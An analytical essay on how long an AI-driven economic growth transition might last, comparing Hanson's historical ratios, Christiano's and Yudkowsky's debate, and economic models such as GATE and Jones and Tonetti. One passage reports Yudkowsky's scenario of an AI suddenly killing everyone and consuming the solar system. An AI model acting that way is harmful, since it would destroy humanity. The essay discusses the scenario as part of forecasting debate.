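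Separate growth modes fit the slowdown since the 1960s better than one long acceleration does, if the economy had already reached the industrial mode by then. The slowdown is then only a modest departure from a steady growth rate. The economy had reached that mode in Hanson's four-term sum, but not in his CES version.

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) gives a cause for both the long acceleration and the recent steady growth. For most of the last 10,000 years, more output led to more people, who produced more ideas and still more output. Then birth rates fell as countries grew richer, and extra output stopped adding people in the same way. In Roodman's figures, the world average fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s.

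On this account, there was one long acceleration, and it ended when the feedback through population weakened. This explanation fits the timing well and requires only a change that demographers have measured directly. World product has doubled about every 20 years since 1975, while in the farming era the average doubling time of the population swung between 570 and 1,600 years from 1000 BC to 1500. Dividing the length of a future transition by the old mode's doubling time would therefore give a much more reliable count than it does for farming.

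## How long would an AI-driven transition last if it kept the past ratios?

If an AI-driven transition took the same share of the old doubling time as industrialisation did, it would last roughly four to eleven years. With the farming ratio from Hanson's fitted curve, it would last only two or three months. Both results assume AI would multiply growth about as much as farming and industry did. If AI raised growth only tenfold, the same formula could give a length from seven years to more than a century and a half.

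### From ratios to years

We can turn an old-mode count back into years:

length in years = old-mode count × current doubling time

The IMF forecasts world growth of 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). At 3.1%, world product doubles in about 23 years. Hanson's estimate of 15 years for the industrial economy is a reasonable lower end for the doubling time.

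| Past ratio | Old-mode count | If the economy doubles every 15 years | If it doubles every 23 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full old doubling | 1 | 15 years | 23 years |
| Industry, Hanson's CES version | 0.47 | 7 years | 11 years |
| Industry, Hanson's four-term sum | 0.31 | 5 years | 7 years |
| Industry, world record for 1700–1950 | 0.28 | 4 years | 6 years |
| Farming, 2,500-year window and foragers doubling every 7,000 years | 0.36 | 5 years | 8 years |
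| Farming, Hanson's CES version | 0.011 | 2 months | 3 months |

These lengths are past ratios multiplied by present doubling times. Hanson did not publish them. The first row is the upper limit implied by his claim that each transition took less time than the economy before it took to double.

The last row is the least reliable, because it depends on Hanson's two-million-year average for forager growth. The row above it replaces that average and gives a transition of years instead of months. The industrial ratios agree much more closely with one another, but they all come from a single event.

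If growth slowed before the transition, every estimate of the transition's length would increase. Roodman describes a conventional expectation that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less this century, as population growth slows and poorer countries catch up. At 2.5% the economy doubles every 28 years, and the ratio of 0.47 gives a transition of 13 years instead of 11.

The 0.47 comes from a model in which the industrial economy eventually doubles every 6.3 years. If we use that doubling time too, the transition takes 0.47 × 6.3, or about three years. Hanson's best-known forecasts use this shorter length.

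### Hanson's forecasts

To choose a growth rate for the next mode, Hanson counted how many times the doubling time had halved at each past transition. It halved 7.2 times between farming and industry, falling from 909 years to 6.3, and 7.9 times between foraging and farming. He took a third figure, 7.3, from the change between the growth of animal brains, when the largest brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, and the growth of the human population. Halving 6.3 years 7.2, 7.9 or 7.3 times gives a new doubling time of 2.3, 1.3 or 2.1 weeks, respectively.

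He then simulated a transition to the slowest of these, with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks, and gave it the same sharpness parameter as industrialisation, 0.094. Since 6.3 years is 143 times 2.3 weeks, the window formula gives

old-mode count = 6.34 / (0.094 × 142) = 0.47

An AI-driven transition that kept the past ratios would last three years. In the simulation, the new mode first noticeably affects growth in 2041. Hanson chose that date for illustration and noted that a transition starting at any other time would look much the same.

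Hanson's 2004 essay sets out a similar scenario year by year. World growth is 6% in 2039 and 2040, and normally varies by about half a percentage point. In 2041 it rises by about that much, so nobody could be sure that anything had changed. It then reaches 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044, 150% in 2045 and 500% in 2046.

These numbers fit the formula well. While the new mode is still small, the growth it adds should slightly more than quadruple each year, and in the essay it rises from half a percentage point to 2, 8 and then 44 points. The formula uses continuous growth rates, so the 500% in 2046 probably means a doubling about every seven weeks, rather than a sixfold increase over the year.

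The three-year window leaves out much of what people would experience as the transition. It starts in 2045, when growth has risen a tenth of the way to its final rate and the economy is already doubling about every five months. About seven years pass between the first half-point rise in the growth rate and the point where growth is 90% of the way to its final rate.

The other forecasts are variations on this scenario. Hanson wrote in IEEE Spectrum that if the next transition were as gradual as industrialisation, the economy would begin to double annually within three years of a noticeable departure from normal growth. Within two more years, it might grow a million-fold. In the simulation with a 2.3-week doubling time, this growth takes closer to three years. Fitting it into two years would require a new doubling time of about ten days, which is within the article's range of a week to a month.

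In the later talk, Hanson was less specific. He expected the transition to take "ten years or less", after which the economy would double about every month for a year or two, until something else happened.

All these forecasts depend on enormous growth. The simulation keeps industry's sharpness parameter, so it also keeps the fitted curve's 34 doublings of output. World product therefore grows about 17 billion-fold during the three-year window, a larger factor than in the two million years before 2000. Hanson allowed that the new mode might hit limits that slow it down. He also thought growth at such rates would reach fundamental physical limits within a few decades at most.

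Hanson's figure of 34 output doublings was already doubtful for industrialisation, because growth since 2000 has not followed the fitted curve. The curve puts world economic growth at about 6% in 2040, as the essay does, but the current rate is about half that, so the simulation starts from a faster-growing economy than ours.

Hanson had earlier doubted that a single technology would cause sudden change. The programmer Hal Finney, who reposted Hanson's 2004 essay to a mailing list, asked how its forecast fitted with another Hanson essay, which concluded that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even a technology as widely useful as the computer. The 2004 essay at least suggests an answer: machines able to do almost every human task would remove a limit that computers had left in place, the slow growth of the human workforce.

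### Christiano's schedule

Christiano also expected growth to speed up greatly, but over several doublings of output. To illustrate, he listed a 20-year doubling ending in 2025, followed by doublings that take 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0.5 years. He had little idea whether the acceleration would begin in 2025, 2045 or 2075.

In this schedule, 17 years pass between the end of the 20-year doubling and the start of the one-year doubling, and world product doubles three times in that period. In Hanson's scenario, the economy goes from the first half-point rise in growth to a growth rate that would double it every year in a little over three years, and output does not quite double in that time.

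Yet 17 years is only 0.85 of a 20-year doubling time, so Christiano's schedule, which he offered as an example of gradual change, also counts as abrupt by Hanson's standard, at least up to the point where output doubles in a year.

Hanson described a transition that kept the past ratios as gradual because it was as smooth as industrialisation in his model. It still fails Christiano's four-to-one test, because output in Hanson's simulation grows by only about 55% in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins.

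The earliest version of Christiano's schedule now looks hard to meet. A doubling between 2025 and 2035 requires average growth of about 7% a year. If the IMF's forecasts for 2026 and 2027 are right, growth would have to average about 8% over the following eight years. This does not affect the versions of the schedule that start later.

A smooth hyperbola that starts from today's growth rate gives a longer transition. With Roodman's preferred B of 0.55, a very large speed-up takes about 2.6 current doubling times of 23 years each, or 60 years. The growth rate takes half of that time to double from 3% to 6%. With a B of 1.03, the lower of Kremer's two estimates, the speed-up takes about 32 years.

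Roodman's own median date for infinite output, 2047, is much sooner because his model has today's economy growing at more than twice its actual rate. He does not expect output to become infinite, and suggests reading the projection as a sign of direction. He thinks output may still increase greatly, most plausibly because of AI, or the economy may collapse if it undermines something it depends on, such as natural resources.

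### How much depends on the size of the speed-up

Forecasts based on past ratios usually assume that AI would make the economy grow 60 to 250 times as fast. Even a tenfold speed-up would raise growth from 3% to 30% a year, with output doubling every 2.3 years. But it would make the transition longer than a larger speed-up would, because the new mode would take more time to outgrow the old one.

The next table applies the window formula to an economy that now doubles every 23 years. Hanson estimated a sharpness parameter of 2.4 for farming and 0.094 for industry. A value of 1 gives a plain sum of two exponentials.

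| Speed-up factor (r) | New doubling time | Window if p = 2.4 | Window if p = 1 | Window if p = 0.094 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 years | 7 years | 16 years | 170 years |
| 30 | 9 months | 2 years | 5 years | 53 years |
| 60 | 5 months | 1 year | 2.5 years | 26 years |
| 144 | 8 weeks | 5 months | 1 year | 11 years |
| 250 | 5 weeks | 3 months | 7 months | 6 years |

If growth becomes ten times as fast, the transition takes 0.7 of an old doubling time when p is 1 and 7.5 old doubling times when p has its industrial value. Hanson's ceiling of one old doubling time therefore doesn't always hold in the model. With the industrial p, it holds only if growth becomes at least 68 times as fast.

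The pattern in the table is easier to see if we divide the length of the window by the new doubling time instead of the old one. That gives the new-mode count:

new-mode count = (6.34 / p) × r / (r − 1)

For a large speed-up, the last fraction is close to 1, so the transition takes about 67 new doubling times with the industrial p, 6 with a p of 1 and fewer than 3 with the farming p. How fast the economy grew beforehand hardly matters, so forecasting the transition's length mostly means forecasting how fast the economy will eventually grow. For example, if the economy ends up doubling every month, 67 doubling times come to about five and a half years, which fits Hanson's "ten years or less".

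Hanson's estimates of the next doubling time have varied widely. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) put it between one month and four years. In the 2000 paper, the four-term sum gave 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years, depending on which past speed-up was repeated. With a p of 1, as in that version, and an old doubling time of 15 years, the transition would last about four months, eight months, seven years or 35 years, respectively.

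The two longer results depend on the unnamed term in the sum. Two versions of his model fit history about equally well, but only one implies that the next doubling time must be a matter of weeks. The abstract of the October 2000 version calls the evidence for a doubling time of days weak.

Hanson also considered a "slow" new mode that doubled every two years, and pointed out that even twenty doublings would take only forty years. But the transition from a 6.3-year mode would take about 200 years if p kept its industrial value. The new mode would then have to end long before the transition into it was complete, so the forecast can't include both a slow new mode and a transition as smooth as the industrial one.

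The table's figure of 170 years has a similar problem. Output would double about 41 times during such a transition, whereas it doubled about four times between 1700 and 1950. Four output doublings correspond to a p of about 0.8, and the 6.3 doublings in the four-term sum correspond to about 0.5. With those values, a tenfold speed-up takes roughly 20 to 32 years. This range is a better guide than 170 years because it does not depend on the part of Hanson's industrial curve that growth since 2000 has not followed.

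We can also keep the output count from the past and let the old-mode count change. If output again doubles four times and growth climbs symmetrically from the old rate to the new one,

length in years = 4 × 2 / (r + 1) × current doubling time

At today's doubling time of 23 years, the past ratios imply a transition of 17 years for a tenfold speed-up, three years for a 60-fold one and 15 months for a 144-fold one. A transition can therefore be as gradual as industrialisation when measured in doublings of output and still be over within two or three years.

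### Are two or three cases enough?

Two past cases are too few to establish three months to eleven years as the range of possible lengths. If the AI transition's ratio were drawn at random from the same distribution as those for farming and industry, each of the three would be equally likely to be the middle one, so the new ratio would have only a one-in-three chance of falling between the other two. With three past cases, the chance of falling within their range would be a half. These chances rest on the favourable assumptions that AI belongs with farming and industry and that we know their ratios exactly.

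Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects a much more sudden change, disputes that AI belongs with the past transitions. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, he discusses predicting an event from a reference class, or set of similar past events, without considering the details of the new case. He accepts that this can work well. For example, students who expect to finish an essay ten days early usually finish about a day before the deadline, as they did last time, and asking them for detailed plans makes their predictions worse.

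Yudkowsky argues that the method works for homework because there are many similar cases with roughly the same causes. Hanson's list has only a few entries (animal brains, foragers, farmers and industry), and they differ from one another about as much as any of them differs from AI. The method's success with homework therefore gives little reason to trust it here, and even less reason to stop considering other arguments once the calculation is done.

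Forecasters can also choose among several reference classes. Another user of the forum Less Wrong had grouped expectations of a technological singularity with beliefs in a coming new world, which he said had always been wrong. Yudkowsky could group self-improving AI with the origin of life and the start of human design, which would suggest a far greater break from the past than farming was. He calls arguing over the choice of class "reference class tennis". Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that it resembled the right class. He prefers to reason about causes, even if that yields only vague predictions.

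Hanson replied in the comments that his case had always included much more than a projection from the last three jumps, and that he had kept debating the subject long after making it. He thought the two methods differed only in degree. In his view, every argument uses abstractions to describe the world, and what matters is how well tested they are. He considered growth rates and doubling times familiar measures that people had used successfully elsewhere. He wanted Yudkowsky to examine the record of "intelligence" and "self-improving" in the same way, and to explain why it was safe to ignore the details those words leave out.

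Yudkowsky answered that we should set aside the labels and list the underlying events. He thought this would show that the invention of agriculture provides very little evidence about AI that improves itself.

The objection weakens the precise forecasts most. The apparent support for a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks comes from the agreement of three past speed-ups, but one of them starts with the size of animal brains, which Hanson acknowledged was not obviously comparable with world product. The objection is less of a problem for the modest claim that growth has changed greatly before, within a period that was short by the standards of the old economy. Garfinkel, who criticizes the data rather than the choice of reference class, concludes in *Does economic history point toward a singularity* that we have less reason to expect an explosion in growth than people might suppose.

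These ratios would not apply to the transition Yudkowsky expects. In a later dialogue about the speed of AI progress, he described growth staying at about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone, with no period of explosive growth in between. If an AI then used up the solar system within days, and we counted that as output, world product would double within a year without first having doubled over four years. The last published economic statistics would still show the old growth mode, with no warning of the change.

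## Do economic models of AI give a transition of similar length?

Some economists and AI researchers forecast growth from how AI might change production, without using the rise of farming or industry as a guide. In most of their models that end in much faster growth, the transition takes between 4 and 30 years, or 0.2 to 0.8 of the present doubling time, and output doubles about two to four times along the way. Industrialisation took 0.28 of the earlier doubling time and 3.9 doublings of output, so the models roughly match the past. But most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth nearly that much, and their forecasts contain no transition to measure.

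### AI output plus human output

If AI could do everything people do, total output would be AI output plus human output. Suppose AI output triples every year, a case Christiano has considered, and everything else keeps growing by 3% a year.

This is Hanson's formula with a p of 1. The transition window opens when AI produces a tenth of all output and closes when it produces nine-tenths. AI output pulls away from the rest at a rate of ln 3 − 0.03, or about 1.07 a year, so

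length of window = 4.39 / 1.07 = 4.1 years

At 3% growth the economy doubles every 23 years, which makes the old-mode count 0.18. The output count is 3.3.

Tripling every year is close to the fastest AI output can grow if the economy is to pass Christiano's original test for AI, which requires total output to double over four years before it first doubles in one year. At that rate, the first one-year doubling starts when AI output about equals all other output and ends when it is three times as large. In the four years before that doubling, AI output grows from almost nothing and total output grows 2.2-fold, so the economy passes. If AI output quadrupled every year instead, total output would grow only 1.7-fold in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and the economy would fail.

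Even with tripling, the economy fails the general four-to-one test, because output grows by only 44% in the eight years before it first doubles within two years.

Christiano thought AI output was already growing more than threefold a year. He raised his estimate of the chance of failing the original test from 30% to 40–50%. He didn't raise it further partly because he expected AI and people to need each other's work, which the simple sum leaves out.

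### Why complementary tasks slow the transition

Two tasks are complements if doing more of one is worth little without more of the other. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one task can make up for a shortage of the other. When it is below 1, even an unlimited amount of one task can't make up for a lack of the other.

Suppose AI's tasks and people's tasks start out equally important, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between them, and AI output triples in a year while human output stays the same. Total output rises by 30%, whereas it would double if the two outputs were simply added together. AI's weight in further growth falls from a half to 7%. If human output stays fixed, total output can never rise more than 35% above its starting level, however much AI produces.

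When tasks are complements, a fast-growing AI sector can't raise the whole economy's growth rate to match its own. Growth speeds up only as AI takes over more of the tasks that people do, and the length of the transition depends mainly on how quickly that happens.

Weaker complementarity lengthens the window but does not prevent the transition. In Hanson's formula, lowering p from 1 to 0.5 doubles both the window in the tripling example, to 8.2 years, and the number of output doublings, to 6.7.

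Christiano thought one likely source of complementarity was that AI would be better at short tasks than long ones. He gave about a 30% chance that this alone would make the change clearly gradual. His critic replied that complementarity would be low enough to ignore in practice. The models below also differ in how much complementarity they assume.

### GATE: investment, computing power and automation

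One of the most detailed of these models is *GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends. It builds on two pieces of work from 2023. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who later helped build *GATE*, argued that an economy can add AI workers far faster than human ones, which could make growth explosive. Davidson modelled how more computing power would let AI automate more tasks. *GATE* uses Davidson's estimates of how much research improves chips.

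In GATE, investment buys computing power and research, more computing power lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. The model assumes that AI can eventually do every task and that a single planner with perfect foresight decides how much to invest. Tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6.

Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks. Growth passes 30% a year, their threshold for "explosive" growth, at 50–70% automation.

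Epoch AI says the gains arrive over roughly a decade. If growth rose in a straight line from 3% to 30% over ten years, the window would last 8 years, or 0.35 of the doubling time at 3% growth, and output would double 1.8 times during it. In the default simulation, most of the rise comes early, with growth reaching 23% in 2027. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) gives a figure of about 30% by 2035. Joining those points gives a window of about 7 years and nearly the same number of output doublings.

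The dates are not reliable as forecasts. The IMF forecasts growth of 3.4% for 2027, and Potlogea and Ho themselves call 23% extremely unlikely. The default simulation also has the world spending $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about fifty times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate project. Erdil has said he doesn't expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

Potlogea and Ho tried to lower the model's growth forecast by adding uncertainty for investors, weaker incentives for research, and workers who never move to new tasks. Growth was still 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks. The prediction that growth will speed up is therefore somewhat more robust than the prediction of when it will start to do so.

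### A twenty-year path to full automation

The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model AI as automating tasks in order of how much computation they need, starting with the least. In their main scenario, AI can do every task after 20 years, and growth rises from about 2% to 18% a year because machines have replaced labour, the scarce input.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) turns this scenario into a yearly path for the world, with growth rising in a straight line between 2026 and 2045. The window on that path lasts about 16 years, during which output doubles 2.2 times. An economy growing at 2.07% takes 34 years to double, so the old-mode count is 0.47, the same as for industrialisation in Hanson's CES version.

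Korinek and Suh also have a faster scenario, in which full automation takes five years. A window drawn the same way would last four years and cover only about half a doubling of output. That is close to a jump, but the window is short almost entirely because the scenario assumes full automation in five years.

### Jones and Tonetti's weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, get a much slower transition from a similar starting point. They call tasks "weak links" because output depends most on the ones that people and machines do worst. Their elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, half of GATE's.

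Jones and Tonetti consider a case where AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a third of the economy, roughly all the cognitive work. With their elasticity, output would rise by less than a fifth, or about a quarter of a doubling. With GATE's elasticity, the same formula gives a rise of nearly 90%.

In their full model, machines improve faster than people, so firms hand more tasks to machines. The extra output pays for research, which improves the machines further. Jones and Tonetti run the model in two ways:

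- If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth in output per person rises from 2.0% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. It eventually approaches 19%. The window would open at 3.7%, so after half a century, or nearly one and a half old doubling times, it still hasn't opened.
- If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Output per person becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

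The second case has no new steady rate, so we have to choose an end point. Stopping at 30% growth a year gives a window of about 28 years, from the early 2020s to the early 2050s. That is 0.8 of the 35 years output per person takes to double at 2% growth. Output per person doubles about four times during the window. Between 2030 and 2040 the path closely resembles a hyperbola with a B of 0.6, which is within the range Roodman estimated from history.

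The 19% in the first case is fragile. It comes from

long-run growth = Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

Here n is population growth, which they set at 1%, and Φ measures how strongly growth feeds back on itself. They get a Φ of 0.95. Growth would settle at 9% if Φ were 0.90, and would explode if Φ were 1 or more. Their approximation for Φ passes 1 if we raise only the elasticity, from 0.3 to 0.5.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) makes a similar criticism of Jones's related work, arguing that the slow growth comes almost entirely from the assumed elasticity rather than the pace of automation. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones agrees that growth can speed up greatly once AI has removed the vast majority of weak links, but the two disagree about how long that takes.

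The historical evidence behind the model is also shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated since 1950, a method they call a "heroic measurement". They estimate that in American business, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that figure falls to 0.1 percentage points.

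### An economy that builds its own workers

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) starts where the other models end, with AI and robots that can do all the work. It uses government tables of what each American industry buys from every other to calculate how fast the whole system could copy itself if it no longer needed people. With 2017 production methods and no new technology, physical output could double about once a year.

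The economy can't reach that pace at once, because it makes too few machines and too many consumer goods. Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore follows 71 industries as investment shifts towards machinery, metals and construction, while consumption stays at its present level. He treats energy production as the best single measure of the economy's size.

| Use of equipment | First doubling complete | Second | Third | Fastest possible doubling |
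|---|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years | 1.3 years |
| Around the clock | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years | 1.0 year |

If equipment is used as it is today, growth during the third doubling averages nearly nine-tenths of its maximum, so the transition takes about eight years and three doublings. American output grew 2.4% in 2025. At that rate it would double in 29 years, so the transition lasts roughly a quarter of a doubling time at the old growth rate.

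This transition still fails the general four-to-one test at its first step. To pass, output would have to double within 17 years before doubling in 4.3 years, but at 2.4% growth it rises by only half in 17 years. The transition fails because the model assumes full automation arrives all at once in today's economy. Binder expects the economy to have already shifted towards automation by that point, which would make growth speed up more gradually at first.

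Construction time and the supply of robots could also slow the transition. Adding a construction lag of about half a year for new factories, while investing half of output, lengthens the first doubling in the round-the-clock case from 2.4 years to 4.3. Binder's simulation also requires about 20 million robots by the fourth year. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that the supply of one precision part currently limits production to about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, which is about thirty times as many as factories make now.

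Binder and Jones disagree about how much output could grow if people must always do some tasks. If people must always do 5% of tasks, perfecting the other 95% would multiply output by about 3.6, or less than two doublings, under Jones and Tonetti's formula. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. Binder says output could grow 20-fold, or more than four doublings, because workers freed from the other 95% of tasks could all move to the remaining 5%. Jones and Tonetti's formula doesn't include this movement of workers. If most people can retrain, Binder's figure is the better guide to how much output could grow before the remaining tasks hold it back.

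### When only the software speeds up

AI could also speed up research on AI long before robots rebuild the economy. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a review of this literature, finds that automating production alone would greatly raise growth. Automating research would bring this increase sooner but might not cause it by itself.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) models the quality of AI software once AI does all the research on it. In the model, the first doubling of quality takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After about 8.5 doublings, or roughly a year and a half, progress is ten times as fast as at the start.

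This is a hyperbola like those fitted to world product, with a B of 0.39. The change is gradual relative to its own initial doubling time, since it takes almost four times as long. But it lasts only a year and a half, about 0.06 of the time world product takes to double, so it might be over when it had barely shown up in growth figures.

### How the counts compare

The table leaves out the software model, which does not forecast economic output, and Jones and Tonetti's slower case, where the window opens only after 2075.

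| Model | Change in yearly growth | Window | Old-mode count | Output count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI output triples yearly | 3% to 200% | 4 years | 0.18 | 3.3 |
| GATE, straight-line version | 3% to 30% | 8 years | 0.35 | 1.8 |
| Binder, equipment used as today | 2.4% to 70% | 8 years | 0.26 | 3 |
| Korinek and Suh, 20 years to automate | 2% to 18% | 16 years | 0.47 | 2.2 |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer case | 2% to 30%, still rising | 28 years | 0.8 | 4 |
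| Industrialisation, 1700–1950 | 0.08% to 3.5% | 250 years | 0.28 | 3.9 |

All five models pass Hanson's standard for an abrupt transition, and in all five the economy grows at least threefold while it speeds up. None gives a transition length close to the two or three months that Hanson's ratio for farming implies.

The agreement with industrialisation is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of these lengths are nearly assumed. The length in the first row follows from the assumption of tripling every year, and the length in the fourth follows from a twenty-year schedule. Binder's eight years exclude the time needed to reach full automation. Only GATE and the model by Jones and Tonetti calculate the pace of automation, and their results differ the most.

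### Forecasts with no new growth mode

Most economists expect a much smaller change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with strong records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median forecast in every group was that the American economy would grow about 2.5% a year.

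The economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, where even "moderate" progress includes AI that completes five-day programming tasks. But they expected businesses to adopt AI slowly, and energy, chips and an ageing population to hold growth back.

The economists gave a 14% chance to the rapid scenario, in which AI outperforms people at many tasks and robots can do nearly all industrial work. Even in that scenario, their median forecast for growth in 2050 was 3.5%, with an 80% range from 1% to 7%. Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* gives the AI experts' median for the same scenario as 5.3%.

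At 3.5% growth, the economy would double every 20 years instead of every 29. That would matter a lot to people's incomes, but it would be a faster version of the industrial mode, with no new growth rate from which to measure a window. Even 7% growth would be only a threefold speed-up, while industrialisation sped growth up roughly 50-fold.

Some forecasts are lower still. In Cunningham's collection, the Penn Wharton Budget Model projects that AI will raise American output 1.5% by 2035, or about a fiftieth of a doubling. AI's largest effect on annual growth is 0.2 percentage points, in 2032.

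These forecasts are hard to reconcile with Binder's calculation if robots really can do nearly all industrial work. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement to weak links. The economists may also expect businesses to take many years to adopt such robots widely. Their 14% is the chance that the technology exists by 2030, not the chance of explosive growth.

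### Has a transition started?

Recent growth figures show no sign of a transition. The IMF's forecast of 3.1% world growth in 2026 is lower than both growth in 2025 and the average for 2000–2019. American growth of 2.4% in 2025 was also ordinary.

This doesn't rule out a transition that is about to start, because a fast-growing sector has little effect on the total while it is small. When AI produces about 0.5% of output in the tripling example, it adds half a percentage point to growth, which is no more than the normal variation Hanson assumed in his scenario. It adds about 1.5 points after one year, 4 after two and 11 after three, when the window opens.

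A slower transition would be even harder to notice. Suppose growth varies at random by about half a point from year to year. On the straight-line version of Korinek and Suh's path, growth rises by about 0.8 points a year, so three years of data would be enough to tell the trend from chance. In Jones and Tonetti's slower case, growth rises by about 0.01 points a year, so it would take roughly fifty years of data.

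The start of the window also depends on the new mode's growth rate, which nobody knows in advance. The window starts when growth reaches about 4% a year if the new rate is 18%, nearly 6% if it is 30%, and about 14% in the tripling example. A year of 5% growth could therefore fall inside the window or before it. Historians can date the start of industrialisation to around 1700, when world growth was only 0.4% a year, because they know that growth later rose above 3%.

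## When do calendar years matter more than doublings?

Suppose all of economic history had happened ten times as fast. Each transition would have taken the same number of doublings, but children would still have taken about twenty years to grow up, so far fewer generations would have lived through it.

Calendar years matter most for judging whether people and institutions can keep up with change. They also matter for growth itself, because slow steps such as construction and testing can hold it back. Some critics argue that output is the wrong thing to track, whether over years or doublings.

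### Transitions in human generations

A human generation, the average age gap between parents and their children, is about 25 to 30 years. It changes little when the economy speeds up.

| Transition | Length | Old-mode count | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming, Hanson's fitted curve | 2,400 years | 0.011 | 80–96 |
| Farming, foragers doubling every 7,000 years | 2,500 years | 0.36 | 83–100 |
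| Industry, Hanson's fitted curve | 430 years | 0.47 | 14–17 |
| Industry, world record for 1700–1950 | 250 years | 0.28 | 8–10 |
| AI, ten-year transition | 10 years | 0.43 | 0.3–0.4 |

Measured in the old economy's doubling times, the AI transition and the fitted industrial one are about equally abrupt, but the industrial one lasts 43 times as long in years. Most of that difference arises because the economy doubled every 909 years before industry and doubles about every 23 years now.

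In a farming economy, one doubling took 30 to 36 generations, so a transition could be abrupt by Hanson's standard and still be too slow for anyone to see much of it in a lifetime. A doubling now takes less than one generation, so any transition that meets his standard today must fit within a generation. Doublings first became this short between 1940 and 1960, when world product doubled in less than 25 years.

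These transitions would have been very different to live through. World product grew by an average of about 1% per generation during the fitted farming transition and about a third per generation between 1700 and 1950. If it doubled four times in a ten-year AI transition, a child born at the start would see it grow 16-fold by age ten.

When change is slow, much of the adjustment can happen as children take up different trades than their parents did. If the same change happens in ten years, there is no time for that, and the people already working would have to change what they do or stop working.

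### Schools, laws and buildings

School from age six to eighteen takes twelve years, which is longer than the whole ten-year transition. A child who started school as the transition began would look for a first job in an economy that their early lessons were not designed for.

Calendar years also matter for lawmaking. Suppose a legislature needs three years to draft and pass a law, however fast the economy grows. World product grew by about 0.2% over three years in the farming era, and grows by about 10% at today's pace. If the economy doubled every year, it would be eight times as large when the law passed as when drafting began.

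*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that in an intelligence explosion the world would have to deal with major challenges much faster than its institutions were designed to, with little time for deliberation or trial and error. Advanced AI could help with some of these challenges, but others would arrive before any AI was capable and safe enough to rely on.

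Some of these delays are easier to shorten than others. Legislatures can pass emergency laws quickly, and AI tutors might shorten some kinds of training, but there is no known way to make children grow up much faster.

### How fixed delays slow a transition

The same delays can lengthen the transition itself. In a 2021 dialogue with Christiano, Yudkowsky pointed out that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and that testing and approval take up nearly all the remaining time, so an AI that designed one in an hour would save only 23 hours.

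The same arithmetic applies to any process with a step that AI can't speed up. If a new product takes one year to design and four years to test, approve and build, making the design work 100 times faster cuts the total from five years to just over four, so progress is only about 25% faster.

Yudkowsky expected such barriers to keep world product near its trend until an AI was powerful enough to get around them. He gave housing and self-driving cars as further examples of regulation holding technology back. Christiano thought there was plenty of room to expand production of factories, solar panels, robots, computer chips and mining equipment. He thought it unlikely that every country would refuse to do so, and very likely that world growth would reach 10% in a year before any AI catastrophe.

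One willing country would be enough to start a transition. But if its share of world product were as small as England's in 1800, even growth of 30% a year there would add less than one percentage point to world growth.

### The time needed to go around a feedback loop

When AI helps build better AI, it creates a feedback loop, and each trip around that loop takes time. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) works out how this time limits growth. The paper calls it the generation time, but "loop time" avoids confusion with human generations.

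Many models of this feedback treat growth as continuous. Some give hyperbolas like those fitted to world product, with the AI's capability in place of output. Forethought replaces the smooth curve with steps, where A_n is the capability after n trips around the loop and T_n is the time that the nth trip takes. In this version, capability becomes infinite in a finite time if and only if two conditions hold:

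- The loop times T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … add up to a finite total, even though there are infinitely many of them.
- A_n grows without limit as n increases.

If the loop times have no finite total, only finitely many trips finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. If A_n has a limit, no number of trips can take it past that limit. But if the loop times have a finite total and A_n grows without limit, infinitely many trips finish by a fixed date and take capability past every finite level.

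A 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff meets both conditions. Suppose computers double in speed in two years and then take over the research. They now work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months, and the times keep halving, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

A small difference in loop times can determine whether capability ever becomes infinite. If the nth trip takes 1/n years, the total time grows without limit, so capability never becomes infinite, however much each trip adds. If the nth trip instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total time is finite, and capability becomes infinite within it even if the nth trip adds only 1/n.

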